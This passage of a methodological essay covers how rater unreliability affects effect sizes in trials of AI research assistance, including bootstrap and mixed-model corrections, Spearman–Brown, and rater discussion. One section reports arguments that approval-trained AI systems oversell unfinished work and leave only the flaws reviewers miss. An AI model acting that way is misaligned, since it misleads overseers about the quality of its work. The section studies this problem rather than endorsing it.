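where SE is the standard error. The first term is the shortcut. The second is the contribution of the uncertain reliability, and it grows quickly as reliability falls because of the cube in the denominator. For novelty, the standard errors of d and the reliability are about 0.21 and 0.11, and the interval widens slightly, to between 0.2 and 1.6.

But the formula always gives a symmetric interval, even though the uncertainty here is lopsided. If the observed effect of 0.57 were exactly right, the true effect would be 0.75 with a reliability of 0.59, but 1.6 with a reliability of 0.13. This is less of a problem in Moss's main simulations, which used reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9.

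The bootstrap handles lopsided uncertainty better, and anyone could run it on Si and colleagues' study because they released all their review scores. The analyst draws 49 human ideas at random from the original 49, allowing repeats, and keeps all the reviews of each idea drawn. The analyst does the same for the AI ideas, then recalculates d, the reliability and the corrected effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the corrected effects form the interval. If the reliability isn't recalculated each time, the result will be no better than the shortcut.

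In some rounds the estimated true-score variance will be negative, so the corrected effect can't be computed. The analyst should still keep these rounds. They are extreme cases of low reliability, where the corrected effect approaches infinity, and leaving them out would make the interval's upper limit too low. If the AI ideas scored higher in such a round, the analyst should count its corrected effect as larger than any finite value. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that the interval for novelty would run from about 0.3 to somewhat more than 2.

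Simulations in *Correlation Attenuation Due to Measurement Error* (2012) support using the bootstrap for corrected correlations. The simple version described above had adequate coverage in all but three of the conditions tested, and a version that adjusts for bias and skew had adequate coverage in all of them. Using the bootstrap instead of the shortcut matters less in large studies with reliable scores. In an example with 2,800 people, *Classical Measurement Errors* found that the bootstrap variance was only about 10% larger than the shortcut's.

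### Estimating the true-score spread directly

With access to the individual reviews, researchers can skip the correction and fit a mixed model. In its simplest form, the model describes each score as a sum:

score = human average + Δ (if the idea is AI-written) + idea + reviewer + remaining error

Here "idea" is how far an idea's true score lies from the average for its arm, and "reviewer" is how generous or harsh the reviewer is. The model estimates the variance of each. The idea variance is the true-score variance, so dividing Δ by its square root gives the true standardized effect. Unlike the reconstruction above, the model also accounts for uneven numbers of reviews and for reviewers who score several ideas.

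Si and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to each criterion, and also let the scores and the AI's advantage vary between topics. The last column below, which they did not calculate, shows each raw difference divided by the square root of the idea variance.

| Criterion | Raw difference (AI minus human) | p-value | Idea variance | Implied true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 1.2 |
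| Excitement | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Feasibility | −0.30 | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.4 |
| Expected effectiveness | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| Overall | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.3 |

For novelty, the model implies a true effect of 1.2, compared with 0.9 from the reconstruction. Both use the same raw difference, so the gap comes entirely from their estimates of how much the ideas truly vary. Most of the gap is probably due to the hand-picked ideas, which only the model included and whose average scores varied less than the others'. Adding them to the reconstruction lowers its true-score variance from 0.71 to 0.42, almost exactly the model's figure.

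It isn't clear which estimate is better. The model's idea variance has a standard error of 0.18, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.76, so the data are compatible with both. Even if the raw difference were exactly right, that interval would allow a true effect anywhere from 0.9 to 3. A mixed model uses the data more efficiently than the formula, but it can't make up for information about the spread of true scores that is missing from the reviews.

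The result for expected effectiveness is also somewhat suspect. The standard error of the raw difference is less than half that for any other criterion, and the test on idea averages was not close to significant. The interval for the idea variance includes zero, so the implied effect has no upper limit.

For novelty, the variance between reviewers was 0.80, about twice the variance between ideas, so a score depended more on how generous the reviewer was than on which idea they were reading.

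### When the raw difference is enough

All of these difficulties come from expressing the effect in standard deviations of true scores. The raw difference avoids them, because random error doesn't bias it. On novelty, the AI's ideas scored 0.76 points higher, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.3. This is the best measure of how much higher reviewers rated the AI's ideas. It is also easy to interpret, because the review form defined the points on the scale. A 6 meant that an idea was reasonably novel and probably different enough from existing work for a new paper. The human ideas averaged 4.9 and the AI's 5.6, so neither group typically reached that level.

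The corrected effect is more useful than the uncorrected one for comparing studies whose scales or reliabilities differ. When the individual scores are available, it is usually better to get both effects from a single mixed model. Moss also prefers models fitted to the raw data, and recommends Spearman's formula for readers who have only a paper's summary statistics.

The uncorrected effect is still worth reporting because it shows how easily another study could detect the difference with similar ideas and the same rating procedure. If researchers publish it with the raw difference and the reliability estimate they used, a reader who doubts that estimate can redo the correction with a different value.

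## When does the correction mislead?

Dividing by the square root of the reliability makes any effect larger, whether or not rater noise had shrunk it. If the reliability estimate is wrong, or if part of the difference between the arms is bias, the corrected effect can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

### The wrong coefficient

The easiest mistake to avoid is using the reliability of a single rating, ρ₁, to correct an effect measured with the average of k ratings, whose reliability is ρₖ. This makes the corrected effect too large by a factor of √(ρₖ/ρ₁), which can approach √k when single ratings are very unreliable. In the research-ideas study, it would have turned an observed effect of 0.57 into 1.2 instead of 0.9.

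Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) report both coefficients in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The ICC was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of all three. An effect calculated from the averages should be multiplied by 1.38, but using the single-psychiatrist ICC would wrongly multiply it by 1.93.

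The same study shows why consistency between the items of a rubric is a poor substitute for agreement between raters. The psychiatrists separately scored the severity and likelihood of a response's potential harm. The two scores correlated at 0.91, so Cronbach's alpha for a scale combining them would be about 0.96. But the single-rater ICCs were only 0.19 for severity and 0.16 for likelihood. Correcting an observed effect of 0.30 with alpha would raise it to 0.31, while correcting it with a reliability of 0.17 would raise it to 0.73.

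Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012) warn in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid* that different sources of error add up. If inconsistent items, changes over time and differences between raters each account for 10% of the variance, the total error is 30%, and the measured effect should be multiplied by 1.20 instead of the 1.05 that corrects for one source alone. But adding the sources can count some error twice. When two experts score the same memo, their day-to-day inconsistency is part of why they disagree, so an ICC between raters already includes it.

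Borrowing a reliability coefficient from another study is also risky. Nimon and colleagues cite a review of 12,994 research reports in which more than half did not mention reliability and another 16% quoted a figure from earlier work as if it applied to their own data. For AI outputs, a coefficient from the same raters may not apply to a different model. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists disagreed more about GPT-5's responses than about other models' when rating how clearly a response stated the AI's limits. A trial of a new assistant therefore needs a reliability estimate from ratings of its own outputs.

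### An imprecise coefficient

Even the right kind of reliability coefficient is only an estimate, and when reliability is low, a small error in that estimate changes the corrected effect a lot. The table shows the corrected values for an observed effect of 0.20 when the estimated reliability is 0.05 too high or too low.

| Estimated reliability | Multiplier | Corrected effect | Range if the estimate is off by 0.05 |
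|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.89 |

An error of 0.05 in the estimated reliability would be small for a study of research ratings. The agreement rate in TASTE implied a reliability of 0.09, with an interval from just below zero to about 0.26. An observed effect of 0.15 would become 0.50 if corrected with a reliability of 0.09, and 0.29 if corrected with 0.26. The interval also includes reliabilities close to zero, where the corrected effect has no upper limit.

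Imprecise reliability estimates tend to make corrected effects too large on average across many studies, even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose the true reliability is 0.10, and half of all pilot studies estimate it at 0.05 and half at 0.15. The resulting multipliers, 4.5 and 2.6, average 3.5, but the correct multiplier is 3.2.

The correction cannot be calculated when the reliability estimate is negative, as with the lung-cancer study's single-rater ICC of −0.15, because a negative number has no real square root. Replacing the estimate with zero would mean dividing by zero, and replacing it with an arbitrary small positive number such as 0.01 would multiply the effect by ten. At most, researchers can use the highest plausible reliability to find the smallest plausible multiplier. For the lung-cancer plans, that reliability was about 0.25 for one expert and 0.40 for the average of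 two, so the multiplier for the averaged ratings would be at least 1.6.

### Bias toward one arm

Suppose the assistant does not improve the memos' merit, but experts give assisted memos an extra 0.3 points because they like the polished prose. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.33 within arms and a reliability of 0.4, as the idea averages in the research-ideas study did, the observed standardized effect is 0.23. The correction raises it to 0.36, although the real benefit is zero.

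If B is the bias in points, the corrected effect is

δ̂ = (Δ + B) / σ_T = δ + B / σ_T

Rater noise shrinks the bias and the real effect by the same proportion, and the correction restores both. A significance test cannot separate the two, because the bias is also a real difference in scores. With 400 memos per arm, the t statistic in this example would be about 3.2, and the organizers would report a highly significant benefit from an assistant that did not improve the memos.

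The bias can also run the other way. If experts recognize AI prose and dislike it, they might take 0.3 points off memos that are really 0.3 points better. The observed and corrected effects would then both be zero on average, however reliable the ratings were.

To separate bias from benefit, the organizers need evidence about the bias. They could have a language model polish a set of unassisted memos without changing the content, then have experts score both versions. The difference in scores estimates B, which the organizers would subtract from the measured effect before applying the correction. This estimate is noisy too, so subtracting it would increase the standard error by about 40% if the polishing test had the same design and size as the main trial. The test would also miss any bias unrelated to style.

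### Correlated errors

Spearman's formula assumes that measurement errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Nimon and colleagues give an example in which they are related. Two variables have a true correlation of 0.50, and each is measured with a reliability of 0.80, so unreliability alone would reduce the observed correlation to 0.40. But the errors in the two measurements correlate at 0.50, which adds 0.10. Each error also correlates at 0.10 with the true value of the other variable, and these two correlations add 0.04 each. The observed correlation is therefore 0.58, which is already above the true 0.50, and Spearman's formula raises it to 0.725.

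Their example with real data is more extreme. They took the average reading and writing scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, for 13 states in 2011, and treated each state's average over several years as its true score. The true correlation between reading and writing was 0.91 and the observed one was 0.90, but Spearman's formula gave 1.33.

A correlation of 1.33 is impossible, so anyone who calculates one knows something has gone wrong. But a standardized effect has no maximum, so an overcorrected effect in a trial may not look suspicious. Nimon and colleagues suggest distrusting any corrected correlation that is much larger than the observed one. At the reliabilities typical of research ratings, that rule would exclude almost every correction. It is probably too strict for trials, where only the ratings contain measurement error because the organizers know which arm each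 memo came from.

The only correlation left to worry about in that case is between the arm and the rating errors, r_AE. For a whole-sample reliability ρ, the formula becomes

r_observed = r_true × √ρ + r_AE × √(1 − ρ)

Random assignment and good blinding make r_AE zero on average, but in any one trial it will differ from zero by chance. With a hundred memos, the difference is typically about 0.10. In the single-expert memo trial, this would move the observed effect up or down by about 0.18, and the correction would enlarge that shift to 0.37. A correct confidence interval already allows for this chance error.

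The correction doesn't account for bias in how experts are assigned to outputs. In the mental-health study, the most lenient psychiatrist's scores averaged 0.55 points higher than the strictest one's on a five-point scale. If the lenient psychiatrist had scored only assisted outputs and the strict one only unassisted outputs, an assistant that had no effect would have appeared to raise scores by more than half a point.

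When the raters of a memo make the same mistake, the correction is too small. Suppose pairs of experts discuss each memo before scoring it, and a persuasive partner shifts both scores the same way. If the two experts share a quarter of the error variance of 2.4, an analyst will mistake those 0.6 units for true differences between memos. The estimated single-rater reliability will be 1.3 / 3.1, or 0.42, instead of 0.23. Correcting the observed effect of 0.28 then gives 0.44 instead of 0.60. Organizers should therefore estimate reliability from scores that experts gave before they talked.

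### Disagreement that is not error

Jafari and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between their three psychiatrists was not error. The psychiatrists had a rubric that described every point on every scale, practised together for 90 minutes, and did not know which model had written each response. Even so, no scale had a single-rater ICC above 0.30. Interviews afterwards suggested that the three had different ideas of what a good response was. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another asked whether the response would keep a distressed person talking and lead them to seek help. The third was most concerned with whether advice suited the user's culture and circumstances.

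The psychiatrists disagreed most about how clearly a response set out the AI's limits (ICC 0.09). The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a response did not present itself as therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses the first psychiatrist scored 4, the third scored 163 as 2. More careful reading would not have resolved this disagreement, because the two were applying different standards.

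Jafari and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 on this scale. Alpha is negative mainly because the psychiatrists' average scores were so far apart, at 3.8 for the first and 2.1 for the third. The paper's interpretation, that when one psychiatrist scored a response high the others systematically scored it low, goes too far, because someone who gives nearly every response a 2 can't be reversing anyone's ranking. In a trial where the same experts score every output, a gap between their averages affects both arms equally.

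The interviews are better evidence that the disagreement was principled. But the study had only three psychiatrists, each with a different outlook, so it can't show whether others would divide along the same lines. AI safety researchers have principled disagreements too. In TASTE, about a fifth of them came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.

### The dispute over job ratings

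Psychologists argued for a long time about whether such disagreement counts as error in supervisors' ratings of their employees, which companies use to check whether their hiring tests work. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' overall ratings of the same employee. Raters were more consistent with themselves than with each other. Researchers have often used the 0.52 to correct the correlation between a hiring test and job performance, which multiplies the correlation by 1.39.

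Murphy and DeShon (2000) objected in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* that differences between raters are not random measurement error. Supervisors differ systematically, so the correlation between their ratings can be higher or lower than the real reliability. Murphy and DeShon recommended generalizability theory, which estimates the variance from each source separately and lets researchers decide which sources to count as error.

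Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that this confuses reliability, which is whether supervisors' scores are consistent, with validity, which is whether they capture good performance. They also thought that Murphy and DeShon's standard would rule out every measurement model in psychology and so make meaningful research impossible. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that modern theory no longer separated reliability and validity so strictly, and that a measurement model should reflect how people produce the scores.

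In the memo trial, the effect is 0.60 if differences in taste count as error and 0.36 if they don't. These differences account for 1.2 of the error variance of 2.4. If they are error, we divide the half-point gain by the standard deviation of the experts' average opinions of the memos, which is √0.7. If each expert's lasting opinion is legitimate, we divide by the standard deviation of one expert's settled opinions about different memos, which is √(0.7 + 1.2), or √1.9. Both calculations are correct. The first suits a funder who wants to know how much the assistant improves a memo's standing in the field, and the second suits a research lead who will judge the memos alone.

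*When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Shen, Cucina and colleagues, 2014) similarly argues that because a hiring system serves the whole organization, it makes sense to predict what different supervisors' ratings have in common. This is a good reason to treat taste as error in many trials, but it doesn't guarantee that the average describes anyone's opinion. If half the experts think the assistant adds a full point and the other half think it adds nothing, the average gain is half a point, which matches neither group's view. Organizers whose experts each score memos from both arms can check for this by estimating the gain separately for each expert.

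Shen and colleagues were responding to *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization* (LeBreton, Scherer and James, 2014), which had criticized the correction for a different reason. LeBreton and colleagues argued that reliabilities as low as 0.52 are too low to use, and tested this by applying the correction to several hiring methods at once. Together, the methods appeared to explain a suspiciously large share of the differences in job performance.

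A simplified version of the test uses the corrected correlations that Shen and colleagues list: 0.54 for work samples, 0.51 for tests of mental ability, 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.41 for integrity tests. If the four methods were unrelated to each other, they would together explain 98% of the variance in job performance, leaving almost none for training, management or luck. Before the correction for unreliable ratings, they would explain 52%.

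Shen and colleagues answer that hiring methods overlap, so their contributions can't simply be added together. They also point out that other estimates of the correlation between supervisors range from 0.45 to 0.60, which makes 0.52 hard to dismiss. Their argument about that number is the stronger one. But LeBreton and colleagues are right that a correction should lead to believable conclusions, and their worry is more serious for research ratings, where reliability is often well below 0.52.

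### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

A correction for unreliability can at best estimate the effect of AI assistance on the raters' average opinion, and that opinion can still predict poorly how the research turns out.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* provides the best evidence of this. In it, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from the research-ideas study. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

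| Criterion (1–10) | AI minus human, before execution | AI minus human, after execution |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.87 | −0.17 |
| Excitement | +1.25 | −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | +1.17 | −0.66 |
| Overall | +0.79 | −0.56 |

After execution, the AI's advantage disappeared on all four criteria. The human ideas scored slightly higher, but none of those differences was significant when each project's scores were averaged into one. The change in the gap between AI and human ideas was significant on all four criteria. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the first reviews were also a poor guide to which individual projects would succeed.

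The first reviewers often had to guess whether a method would work. One wrote that an idea would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might well not work. Once there were results, reviewers could see that some methods barely beat a simple alternative, lacked comparisons or needed a lot of computing. In six AI projects, the researchers ran an automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human participants, which made those projects less impressive. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

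The size of the reversal probably makes the first reviewers' judgment look worse than it was. Across all the ideas in the original study, the AI's advantage was only about 0.3 points for expected effectiveness and 0.1 overall, much less than among the ideas that the researchers carried out. The AI ideas they carried out had probably been luckier in their first reviews than the human ones, and that luck would not have carried over to new reviewers. Some of the fall would therefore have happened even if the second group had only read the written ideas.

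Still, correcting the first scores would have made the AI's advantage look larger just before it disappeared. The corrected effect of about 0.9 for novelty was a reasonable estimate of how a very large panel would rate the written ideas, but not of how the projects would turn out. Ideas from current AI systems might hold up better, but reviewers of a written proposal still have to guess at its results.

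### Blind spots that reviewers share

In alignment research, doing the work may not expose the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment is *systematically* flawed on some of the field's central tasks. In most sciences, later experiments gradually correct such errors, but nobody can safely run the decisive test on a dangerous model.

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different flaws. If three experts each have an independent 70% chance of noticing an ordinary flaw in a memo, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if the flaw rests on an assumption that everyone in the field makes, all three will miss it. They will also give the memo similar scores, so the shared blind spot can raise the ICC and make the correction look safer.

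Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI-generated research than for human research. Developers train models partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks right. Training discourages the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are increasingly the kind that reviewers overlook. An assistant trained this way could remove the flaws that experts would have noticed and leave the others. The assisted memos would then score higher even if they were no more likely to be correct, and every expert on the panel would share this bias.

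So far this is mostly an argument, because errors that reviewers don't notice are hard to count. Bowkis and colleagues cite cases of AI systems overselling unfinished work and producing convincing but false proofs, though they acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They suggest studying the problem with tasks that a specialist can check but a non-specialist can't, or with research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. A trial's organizers could borrow the first idea by having non-specialists score memos whose flaws specialists have already identified. If assistance raised the scores without reducing the number of flaws, that would be direct evidence of a blind spot.

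### The case for correcting

The uncorrected effect can mislead too, because anyone who reads it as the true effect is assuming a reliability of 1. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), a blog post on measurement error, gives the example of a personality researcher who finds a correlation of 0.7 between two tests taken at different times and concludes that people have changed considerably. If each test has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.88, and most of the apparent change is noise. Schmidt (1999) argues that no measurement is free of error, so researchers can't test theories accurately without controlling for it.

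Leaving the effect uncorrected amounts to assuming a reliability of 1, which for research ratings is a worse guess than almost any estimate. Suppose the observed effect is 0.30, and the organizers know only that the reliability is between 0.2 and 0.5. The corrected effect is then between 0.42 and 0.67, which is a wide range, but the uncorrected figure is well below it.

Leaving effects uncorrected also makes studies look more inconsistent than they are. *Obtaining Unbiased Results in Meta-Analysis* warns that ignoring measurement error can distort estimates of both the average effect and how much effects vary between studies. A reviewer might look for a reason why an assistant seemed to work better in one trial than in another, when only the reliability of the ratings differed.

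Some of the failures above, such as a bias toward polished prose or a blind spot that all the raters share, also distort the raw difference and the observed effect. The corrected effect is more robust than the raw difference when experts hedge toward the middle of the scale. Hedging shrinks the raw difference and the spread of true scores by the same proportion, so the corrected effect doesn't change.

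Shen and colleagues conclude that the correction is necessary for explaining true scores but not for explaining the scores that raters actually gave. That seems right, provided that readers can see how much the corrected result depends on the reliability estimate.

### What to report

A careful report gives the raw, observed and corrected effects, along with the reliability estimate and its interval. The example below shows the results if two experts score each of the hundred memos, no two memos share an expert, and the estimates happen to equal the true values.

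| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.50 points | −0.05 to 1.05 |
| Observed effect (d) | 0.36 | −0.03 to 0.76 |
| Reliability of the two-expert average, within arms | 0.37 | 0.06 to 0.58 |
| Corrected effect | 0.60 | −0.1 to 1.3 or more |

The last interval uses Moss's formula, so its upper limit is probably too low. Even if the observed effect were exactly right, the corrected effect could be anywhere from 0.48 to about 1.5, given the interval for the reliability. The raw difference shows that the data are compatible with no benefit, but a reader who saw only the 0.60 might think the trial had found a substantial one.

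The organizers should also report which ICC they used, how many ratings went into each score, and whether the experts had discussed the outputs before giving the ratings used to estimate reliability. They should describe the experts, because a different pool might have different tastes. If they tested for bias toward AI prose, they should report the result beside the raw difference. If the interval for the reliability includes zero, the corrected effect has no upper limit, so they should give its smallest plausible value and leave out the point estimate.

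## How much does adding raters help?

With three experts per memo instead of one, the reliability of the memo trial's scores rises from 0.23 to 0.47, and with ten it reaches 0.74. Most of the gain comes from the first few experts. The gain depends on the experts making different mistakes, because averaging can't remove an error they all share.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

The formula behind these figures dates from 1910, when the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in the *British Journal of Psychology*. Psychologists mostly use it to predict how much lengthening a test improves its reliability, but it works the same way for adding raters.

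Suppose k experts score a memo. Each score is the true score plus that expert's error, so the average score is the true score plus the average error. If the errors are independent and each has a variance of σ_E², their sum has a variance of kσ_E². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves σ_E²/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

ρₖ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²/k)

In a single score, true differences make up a share ρ₁ of the variance and error makes up the rest, 1 − ρ₁. Substituting these shares and multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

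ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

| Single-rater reliability (ρ₁) | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The first row is close to the TASTE ratings before discussion, and the second is close to a single review in the research-ideas study. The observed effect grows more slowly than the reliability because it is proportional to the square root of the reliability. If the true effect is 0.5 and ρ₁ is 0.22, the observed d is 0.23 with one rater, 0.34 with three and 0.43 with ten.

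Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a chosen reliability:

k = ρₖ(1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁(1 − ρₖ))

If a single rater's reliability is 0.22, a panel needs 9 raters to reach 0.7, 15 to reach 0.8 and 32 to reach 0.9. If it is 0.1, the panel needs 21 raters to reach 0.7 and 36 to reach 0.8. Few trials could pay that many alignment researchers to read every memo, and the same money could buy more memos.

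The problem is milder in journal peer review. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, a meta-analysis, puts the average reliability of a single review at 0.34. Averaging two reviews would raise that to 0.51, and averaging four would raise it to 0.67. The meta-analysis also cites earlier work that found considerable benefits in using three or four reviewers instead of two.

### Why published ICCs fit the formula

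Published ICCs often match the formula almost exactly. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared six senior diabetes clinicians with an AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The clinicians and the system each wrote 144 answers to patients' questions. Three of the clinicians scored each answer without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it, and nobody scored their own answers. The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.272. The formula predicts 0.528 for the average of three raters, and the reported figure is 0.529. The prediction is also within 0.001 of the reported figure for each of the six separate criteria.

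This match doesn't show that adding raters works, because both ICCs come from the same estimates of the true-score and error variances. The three-rater ICC just divides the error variance by three, as the formula does. The two figures would match even if the clinicians had copied each other's scores.

To test the formula properly with new raters, researchers could estimate ρ₁ from one set of clinicians, then recruit two more panels of three, with no contact between the three groups. If the formula holds, the two panels' average scores should correlate at about 0.53. With 288 answers, chance would typically move that correlation by only about 0.04. The prediction could fail if the new clinicians were less careful, or if the members of each panel had trained together and shared an outlook. Repeatedly splitting one group of raters into random halves would be a much weaker test, because the average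 result depends almost entirely on the same correlations between individual raters.

The diabetes figures are also a poor basis for planning, because they pool the AI's answers with the clinicians'. The AI scored 0.78 points higher on a five-point scale, and that gap counts as true variance in the ICC. Single-rater ICCs were highest for empathy and actionability (0.32 each), where the gaps were largest, and lowest for clinical accuracy (0.09) and guideline adherence (0.10), where the gaps were smallest. The difference in ICCs is therefore not good evidence that clinicians find empathy easier to judge than accuracy.

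The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.154 within the AI's answers and 0.045 within the clinicians' answers. An organizer who planned with the pooled ICC would expect seven raters to give a reliability of 0.7. Based on the within-group estimates, reaching that reliability would take 13 raters for the AI's answers and 50 for the clinicians', although both estimates are imprecise.

### Unequal raters and shared errors

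The formula assumes that all raters are equally reliable. Suppose the memo trial's organizers can afford only one expert per memo, so they add two students whose errors have three times the variance of the expert's. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.47 for three raters, but the plain average of these three raters' scores would have a reliability of only 0.27. If the students' error variance were five times the expert's, the average would be less reliable than the expert's score alone. Giving the students' scores less weight would avoid this.

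The formula also assumes that all raters estimate the same true score. If alignment researchers belong to two schools of thought and the organizers recruit raters from only one, a larger panel will measure that school's opinion more precisely without getting any closer to the field's average opinion.

Even a panel drawn from the whole field can only measure the field's opinion, including any mistakes that everyone makes. Suppose the true-score variance is 0.7, of which 0.4 reflects merit and 0.3 reflects the experts' shared preference for ambitious proposals, which is unrelated to merit.

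| Experts per memo | Reliability of the average | Correlation with merit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.76 |

With a hundred experts, the scores are almost perfectly reliable, but their correlation with merit has nearly stopped rising. The organizers can estimate the reliability from the ratings but not the correlation with merit, so they couldn't tell from the data that they had reached the ceiling. Alignment reviewers may share blind spots, which would set a ceiling of this kind.

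### Averaging versus discussion

Raters can also combine their opinions by talking. In TASTE, Baig and colleagues compared discussion with simple averaging. They started with preferences that researchers held with strong confidence before discussion, and averaged each researcher's scores with their discussion partner's. They then checked the resulting preferences against those of the two researchers in the other pair.

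| Scores used | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| Average of the two partners, before discussion | 57% | 44 |
| One researcher, after discussion | 68% | 58 |

Baig and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion adds information that averaging does not, but the evidence is weak. Even if all the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for discussion's 11-point advantage over averaging would run from about −8 to 30 points.

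The test also had little chance of showing that averaging helps. Agreement of 59% implies a reliability of about 0.28 for one researcher, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.44 for the average of two. But the averages were checked against only one outside researcher, whose scores are also noisy. The correlation between a two-person average and one outsider's scores is √(0.44 × 0.28), or about 0.35, which corresponds to agreement of 61%. Averaging could therefore have worked exactly as the formula predicts and raised agreement by only about two percentage points, a difference that would take thousands of comparisons to detect. The expected rise is somewhat larger in practice because Baig and colleagues dropped pairs whose averaged scores were less than a point apart, which removed some of the close comparisons.

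This test favored discussion. The outside researchers had also discussed the proposals with each other by then, which may have made their scores less noisy. Researchers reported their confidence again after discussion, so the 68% comes from a different set of judgments. Without the confidence filter, agreement did not improve after discussion.

Discussion should still help sometimes. If one of two experts misreads a memo and gives it a 2 instead of a 4, averaging removes only half of the error, while a conversation might remove all of it. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, agreement among people classifying material for a literature review rose from 45% to 88% after they discussed their judgments. The paper attributes the increase to the correction of mistakes and misunderstandings, but these people had just talked to each other, so some of it may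 be due to persuasion.

When partners persuade each other, their errors become correlated. If discussion corrects no errors and leaves two experts sharing a quarter of their error variance, as in the earlier example, the reliability of one expert's score would appear to be 0.42, and the formula would give 0.59 for their average. The true reliability of the average would be 0.32, lower than the 0.37 for two experts who never spoke. The organizers would therefore think discussion had greatly improved the ratings, although it had made them slightly less reliable.

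Something similar seems to happen in grant review. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and divided them into four panels, which scored applications from the same pool of 25. After discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with each other, although Pier and colleagues had expected them to converge.

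Four panels is a small sample, but other studies suggest the same thing. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, summarize earlier experiments in which discussion raised agreement within groups but not between them. They warn that this can create a false sense of reliability. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* cites a study of hospital quality that reached the same conclusion, and describes an experiment in which reviewers who saw scores from fictitious colleagues changed their own scores 47% of the time.

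It isn't clear exactly how discussion brings raters' opinions closer together. Stelmakh and colleagues tested one explanation, that everyone follows the first speaker. For 1,544 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, they asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion. They found no evidence that the choice of reviewer affected decisions on the papers. The reviewers wrote to each other anonymously online, so the result may not apply to a meeting where a senior researcher speaks first.

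Whatever the cause, organizers need to check reliability with raters who weren't in the same discussion, as Baig and colleagues did. They could collect independent scores first, then have two separate groups discuss a sample of the memos and correlate the groups' average scores. If the correlation is no higher than the formula predicts from the independent scores, discussion probably added little beyond averaging.

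### Language models as extra raters

A language model can score every memo many times at little cost, but each new score adds little information because it mostly repeats the earlier ones. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 4, a Google model, rate messages from online policy discussions in three separate runs. Ratings from different runs correlated at 0.88. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three such runs a reliability of 0.96.

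That reliability measures only how closely Gemma's runs agree with each other. On a sample of 89 messages, the combined score from the three runs correlated at 0.70 with the combined score from three human raters. If extra runs remove only run-to-run noise, a single run would have correlated with the human score at about 0.67, and an unlimited number would reach only 0.72. The remaining gap between 0.72 and a perfect correlation comes from noise in the human ratings and from lasting differences between the model's judgment and people's. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correlated with Gemma at 0.77, so it added more new information than another run of Gemma would have.

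Even different models often make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the average of their errors is as noisy as the average from a smaller number of independent judges:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

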